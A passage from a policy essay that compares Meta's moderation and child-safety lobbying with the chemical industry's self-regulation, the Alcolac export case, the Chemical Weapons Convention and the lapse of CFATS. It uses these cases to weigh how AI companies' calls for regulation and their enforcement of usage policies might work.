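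The ADL tested enforcement more directly in early 2026 by reporting 150 Instagram accounts and 103 posts that it thought broke the rules. Instagram removed 11 accounts and 8 posts, according to Israel National News, and said it lacked the capacity to review 20 of the reports. The ADL may read the rules more strictly than Meta does, but a company that relies on user reports needs enough staff to review them.

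Meta dropped moderation rules nearly six years after Zuckerberg first called for regulation. By then he planned to work with Trump against governments that were "pushing [companies] to censor more", as FIRE, an American free speech group, recorded. The call for regulation doesn't seem to have replaced those rules. Meta had tightened its moderation when politicians and advertisers wanted more of it, and loosened it when the incoming president wanted less. American law required neither, so Meta could change course quickly.

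### Asking for a duty on someone else

Meta still asks for laws on children's safety, but the laws it wants would put the duty mostly on Apple and Google. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta was campaigning for a federal law requiring app stores to get parents' approval before children download apps. A polling firm Meta hired found that 79% of parents wanted to approve their children's downloads. That result doesn't show whether those parents would accept Meta doing less.

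Meta also helps fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups that promotes these bills, according to three people cited in Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025). At the same time, Meta belongs to the trade group NetChoice, which opposes all age-verification laws and was suing to block some of those Meta preferred. Apple and Google, by contrast, were lobbying in October 2026 to remove liability from draft online safety bills, according to *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills* (McConvey, 2026).

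Checking ages in app stores has merits. Thayer (2025) argues that app stores are the natural place for the checks because almost everything on a phone passes through Apple or Google. With a single check, a family would also show its documents to one company instead of forty. But a child can open Instagram in a web browser without using an app store, and an age check does nothing about what Instagram shows to a 14-year-old whose parents said yes. An opinion article in Deseret News (2025) complained that Apple would handle the paperwork for Meta's harmful products "while Meta faces zero accountability".

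That overstates what has become law. Texas began enforcing its app store age verification law on June 4, 2026, and Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026) reports that app developers must connect their apps to Apple's age-checking tools or face penalties of up to $10,000. So Meta has duties there too, though the stores do the checking. The Supreme Court declined to block the law in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*). Alabama's similar law takes effect on January 1, and a trade group for Apple and Google has sued the state's attorney general over it. *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* (Everett, 2026) describes the Alabama law as backed by Meta.

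Of the four tests, the one about cost matters most here. Meta could already check ages more strictly without a law. If it did so alone, some teenagers would move to a rival, which gives it some excuse for waiting, but less for asking legislators to regulate app stores without also asking them to regulate its own checks.

### What binding law did in Europe

The European Union passed the kind of law Zuckerberg had described. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires them to let users report illegal content and appeal against removals, to assess the risks their services create, and to pay for independent audits. It does not list forbidden opinions. The European Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of worldwide revenue. In January 2025, when he announced the cuts to moderation, Zuckerberg accused Europe of institutionalising censorship.

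The Act has made more information public. Meta now publishes how many requests it receives from EU governments, by country and type of violation. But counts of requests and removals have the weakness already described, and Meta's prevalence figures are worldwide, so they can't show whether the law has reduced the harmful content Europeans see.

In 2019 Zuckerberg wanted every major service to report quarterly on harmful content, as companies do for their finances. The Act requires the largest platforms to report twice a year. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the company would match that timing from 2026 and publish its own reports every six months. It still breaks the numbers down by quarter, so the main loss for readers is that some figures arrive later. Even so, Meta had asked for a stricter rule and then cut its own reporting back to what the law required.

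The best evidence that the Act restrains Meta is that the company's January 2025 retreat began in the United States. Meta reports to the EU under a code of practice on disinformation attached to the Act. In its report for the second half of 2025, updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) was still evaluating how the January 2025 announcement applied to its practices in the EU. The law may have made Meta more careful, since dropping fact-checkers in Europe could look like a failure to manage a risk. But Meta had always planned to start in the United States, where it wanted to please the new government, so the delay might have happened anyway.

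The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for failing to remove harmful posts. Regulators can prove such breaches more easily than bad moderation, and companies will probably adjust first to the duties that officials can check.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

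Section 230 protects Facebook from liability for posts because its users write them. But when someone asks ChatGPT for help with a suicide note, OpenAI's model writes the answer. The statute doesn't cover content a company helped to create, so it probably doesn't protect AI developers from liability for much of their chatbots' output, although the courts haven't settled the question.

A developer that asks for conditional immunity is asking for more than Zuckerberg was, so its request deserves more scrutiny. But a developer without immunity risks a lawsuit when it cuts its enforcement, a risk Facebook seldom faced between 2018 and 2021. A sudden retreat like Meta's is therefore riskier for OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta's legal position has weakened since plaintiffs began suing over the design of its products instead of particular posts. In August 2026 it proposed a very large settlement of claims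 over social media harm, according to Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026).

If OpenAI's First Amendment defence in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits succeeds, the AI and social media industries will look more alike, and people will again depend mostly on the company's own rules.

Outsiders can also monitor social media more easily than chatbots. Users see and report one another's posts, and researchers can collect millions of comments, but only the user and the developer see a chatbot conversation. An AI company could still use Facebook's best measure by sampling conversations at random, removing names, having people label them, and publishing the share that break its usage policy.

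Checking a random sample of users would tell the public far more about common violations, such as sexual images of real people, than a count of banned accounts. It would not work for the rarest and worst violations. Larkfield has 10 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, so a random sample of 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including any of them. For those cases, outsiders would still need to set up test accounts and see whether the company responds.

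## What happened when chemical companies asked for regulation

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Another of the company's plants, in West Virginia, leaked soon afterwards. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

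In October 1989, members of the chemical industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified a self-regulatory code named Responsible Care, and the association made it a condition of membership. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the association wanted to win back public support and expected stricter laws. Adopting the code was nearly the opposite of calling for regulation. But the industry later asked for binding rules on chemical weapons and plant security, so its record shows what companies did with and without a law.

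Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the code didn't say how much pollution to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

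### Whether members polluted less

American plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. The agency decides what they must count, so a chemical company can't improve its figures by redefining a violation, the way Facebook could.

King and Lenox used these reports in 2000 to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and type. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during those years. Their study is weak evidence that the code worsened members' performance and provides no evidence that it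 helped.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began cutting theirs faster after 1990, while members kept to their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to non-members. They also concede that members may have reported emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

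A company may join the code because it finds it hard to cut pollution and wants help, so a simple comparison of members and non-members would make the code look responsible for problems the company already had. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They needed a factor that affected whether a company joined but not how much a given plant polluted, and one they used was the condition of the company's other plants. For example, local politicians might press Dow Chemical about a plant in New Jersey, and Dow might join the code partly for that reason. Its Louisiana plant would then be under the code too, even though the pressure had nothing to do with that plant's emissions.

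One study found that plants owned by members of the industry's code released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant's progress back nearly four years.

The method assumes that Dow's engineers don't apply lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana. The size of the effect also varies with the data. An earlier draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* covered 2,735 plants and found no difference in most comparisons and an increase of 7–9% in a few. Neither version found that the code reduced the average member's pollution.

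### Why a code without penalties attracts poor performers

King and Lenox found that large, well-known companies were more likely to join the Responsible Care code, as one would expect, since they had the most reputation to lose. But companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join. They had more reason to do so because activists, regulators and lawyers were more likely to pursue them, and members could say that they followed accepted practice.

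Suppose an association of AI companies launches a similar code. Membership costs $2 million a year in fees and paperwork and cuts a company's losses from lawsuits, inspections and bad publicity by a fifth. A careful company that expects to lose $5 million a year would save only $1 million, so it would stay out. Larkfield, which expects to lose $50 million, would save $10 million, so it would join.

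Larkfield could also spend $6 million a year on extra reviewers, which would reduce its expected losses by $7 million before any discount for membership. These are its yearly costs in millions of dollars:

| Larkfield's choice | Expected losses | Reviewers | Membership | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out, hire nobody | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Stay out, hire reviewers | 43 | 6 | 0 | 49 |
| Join, hire nobody | 40 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
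| Join, hire reviewers | 34.4 | 6 | 2 | 42.4 |

Larkfield would hire the reviewers if it had not joined the code. Because its membership badge already reduces the damage, the reviewers would now cost more than they save. The code has made Larkfield's chatbot more dangerous, although Larkfield has broken no promise.

If the association expelled members that didn't hire enough reviewers, Larkfield would lose its cheapest option and would join and hire. But antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another, and an association that depends on members' fees is reluctant to expel them. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulating body, which had a government regulator behind it. That body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The voluntary AI safety alliance that formed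 after the Hugging Face hack would need similar backing from a regulator to avoid becoming a refuge for its worst members.

Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the Responsible Care code began. The industry was protecting its reputation, and a code can do that without reducing pollution.

### Accidents and outside auditors

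The code did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

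Members may have done better here because an accident damages a company's own equipment and stops its production, while most pollution harms the neighbours. If so, the code helped companies do what was already profitable, much as Larkfield's second readings would.

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform. Certification started in 2005, and all members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits.

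*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the code between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but a large one should have shown up.

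The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, but the code still set no limit on how much the company released. A plant could have high emissions, keep excellent records of them, and pass. The yearly outside review of Anthropic's safety framework has the same weakness.

Another possible reason is that certification could add little once the law required non-members to do most of what the code did. Government rules covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002, according to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues.

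### Alcolac's order book

A customer making a weapon from a chemical company's products is closer to the problem that usage policies address than pollution is, because the company causes pollution itself.

In the 1980s Alcolac, a Baltimore company, sold a solvent for textile dyes and inks that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Iraq was then using chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population. The victims alleged that Alcolac had known since 1982 that the chemical could go into mustard gas, and that American officials had warned the company about export restrictions. In *Aziz v. Alcolac* (2011), the Fourth Circuit accepted these allegations as true for the purposes of the appeal.

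In late 1987 Alcolac nevertheless filled an order from a German company that was about ten times larger than any it had received before. The shipment was bound for Iran. Customs officers intercepted it, replaced the chemical with water and tracked it, according to JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast*. Around the same time, Alcolac sold four shipments to a new customer in Brooklyn, allegedly knowing that it was a shell company set up to buy the chemical and send it on through Europe. Those shipments reached Iraq, which made the chemical into mustard gas and used it on the Kurds.

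In February 1989, Alcolac pleaded guilty to one violation of export law over the German order. The government did not prosecute it for the sales that reached Iraq.

Kurdish victims and their families later sued Alcolac, and in 2011 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. One of the two statutes they relied on allowed suits only against people, not companies. The other required them to show that Alcolac sold the chemical for the purpose of helping Iraq commit its crimes, and their allegations weren't sufficient. Purpose is harder to prove than recklessness, the standard in Illinois's SB 3444. The victims might have fared differently with an ordinary negligence claim, but they received no compensation from Alcolac's conviction under export law.

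Alcolac could have refused these orders without waiting for better laws. The size of the German order and the nature of the Brooklyn customer were both warnings the company could see before it shipped anything.

The biochemical company MilliporeSigma handled a similar problem better more recently. From 2016 to 2023 it sold products to two people in Florida, who resold them to China with false export papers. Its compliance staff discovered the scheme and the company reported it. The Justice Department declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma, the first time its National Security Division had done so for a company under an updated programme that rewards disclosure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Biochem Company Avoids Prosecution After Disclosing Role in China Export Scheme* (2024). The two buyers pleaded guilty.

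The scheme lasted about seven years, so MilliporeSigma did not act especially quickly. But the threat of prosecution, with leniency for companies that come forward, gives staff who find a suspicious customer a strong argument to put to their managers. OpenAI's reviewers had no such argument when they banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

### Inspectors in the industry's own plants

In September 1989, seven months after Alcolac's plea, representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers pledged to help achieve a global ban on chemical weapons. The pledge mattered because private sales, often beyond governments' reach, had helped spread the weapons over the previous decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*.

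The treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in January 1993. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses, so a ban on weapons alone would have been hard to check. Companies therefore have to report what they make and use, and international inspectors can visit commercial plants.

*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the major American chemical companies supported the treaty but feared high costs and the theft of trade secrets. Senators were so used to industry opposition that they acted surprised when a chemical executive lobbied for the treaty, according to *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997). Fred Webber, who headed the chemical trade association, told the Senate that the industry had helped develop the inspection rules and had repeatedly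 tested them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*.

By the four tests, this was a good call for regulation. It addressed the risk that Alcolac's sales had created, it sought rules that would bind the companies asking for them, and no company could have inspected its competitors, let alone a foreign government's factories. In 1998 Congress passed a law requiring American plants to file declarations and admit the inspectors.

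The companies also expected to profit. President Clinton warned that if the United States stayed out of the treaty, its chemical companies would face trade restrictions that could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars in sales (Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The Office of Technology Assessment thought the treaty might eventually loosen American export controls. Expecting to profit doesn't make the companies' support insincere, just as Larkfield's gain wouldn't discredit its lobbying for a screening law.

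Smaller companies had more to lose from inspections. At a hearing in April 1997, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Houston company with about 200 employees, said his company made none of the chemicals on the treaty's lists but would still be open to inspection. He guessed that a visit could cost up to $50,000. He was more worried that an inspector watching one of the company's reactors would learn everything that made the product worth selling. The biggest companies mostly made common chemicals by methods that anyone could license, he said, so a rival would learn little from an inspection.

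Johnson's account fits Stigler's theory of why established companies welcome regulation. Anthropic and Microsoft both propose exempting small developers from testing, so the objection that regulation favors established companies applies less to their plans than to the treaty.

### When the plant security rules lapsed

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Americans worried that terrorists might attack chemical plants or steal from them. In 2002 the trade association added a mandatory security programme with outside verification to its own code, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) followed several years later. Plants had to tell the government which dangerous chemicals they stored, and plants that the government judged high-risk had to write and follow a security plan. The rules covered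 about 3,200 sites in May 2023, according to Chemical Processing's *Bill Failure Jeopardizes Chemical Industry Security*.

The programme's legal authority was due to expire in July 2023, and the industry asked Congress to renew it. The House voted 409–1 to do so, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the rules lapsed. In September 2024, the industry was still asking for the rules to be restored, in the American Chemistry Council's *ACC, ACD Underscore Value of CFATS Program* (2024).

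For more than a year, then, companies were free to drop anything they had done only because the law required it. Paul predicted that they would drop nothing. "You think they're going to run out and tear down their fence", he asked in Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Nobody seems to have published a survey of what the plants did, so his prediction remains untested.

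He is probably right about fences. Suppose a plant spent $500,000 on its fence and pays $200,000 a year for night guards. Once the law lapses, tearing down the fence would save nothing, but dismissing the guards would save $200,000 a year. A plant that opens after the lapse could also avoid paying for a fence. Any decline in security would therefore be gradual, affecting guards, training and new sites, and a visitor in the first few months would hardly notice it. Similarly, an AI company has already paid to train its filter but must keep paying its reviewers.

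The American Chemistry Council (2023) cited an official estimate that plants had increased their security measures by almost 60% under the rules. If so, many had been doing much less than they could have. But both the council and the officials wanted the programme renewed, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. Council members also still had their own code, under which auditors checked security along with safety and pollution, while other plants had no such fallback.

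Under CFATS, the government checked plant workers against its database of suspected terrorists. Even a careful company couldn't replace this screening, because companies can run ordinary background checks but can't search that database. The American Chemistry Council's *Industry Letter Urging Congress to Restore CFATS* quotes officials as saying that about 9,000 new people a month went unscreened after the program lapsed. At that rate, the total had reached about 120,000 by September 2024.

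This part of the request can't have been an excuse for inaction. AI companies are in a similar position when they ask officials for intelligence about foreign hackers, or for tests that require classified knowledge of weapons. The council also had a less public-spirited reason to want a federal law. It warned that the lapse would allow "a patchwork of federal and state regulations". OpenAI used much the same words in Illinois when it argued for a liability shield.

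### How AI differs from chemicals

Once Alcolac had shipped its solvent, it couldn't see what the Brooklyn company did with it or get it back. OpenAI and Anthropic run most of their models on computers they control, so they receive each request to those models as it is made. They can refuse it, read the conversation around it and close the account. A chemical supplier has a much better excuse than they do for saying that only a government can stop misuse, because only a government can follow the goods across borders.

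Users lose some privacy because AI companies can see their conversations. An order for solvent reveals little about the buyer's life, but a chatbot conversation may contain a user's most private thoughts, so the argument against reporting too many people to the police has no real counterpart in the chemical industry. AI companies may also know less than chemical companies about who their customers are. Alcolac at least had a company name and a delivery address, while the Tumbler Ridge attacker could open a second ChatGPT account.

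Outsiders know much less about AI companies' enforcement than about chemical plants' emissions. King and Lenox doubted that anyone could do a study like theirs in most other industries, because few have to publish so much data. If a law required AI companies to report flagged accounts, closed cases and police referrals in a standard form, researchers could compare the companies that sign a voluntary code with those that don't.

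Developers that publish their models' weights are in a position much closer to Alcolac's, and a usage policy attached to the download is little more than a request. In one respect, they have even less control than a chemical supplier. A customer who uses up a chemical has to order more, which gives the supplier another chance to notice something odd. A downloaded model never runs out, anyone can copy it for free, and often the developer has no order to examine even for the first download.

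For these developers, the main chance to prevent misuse comes before publication, when they test the model and decide whether to release the weights. A developer that asks for mandatory testing before release is asking for a rule on the one decision it still controls. It can run such tests without waiting for the law, but holding back a model that fails them would be harder, because a rival might publish a similar one the next month.
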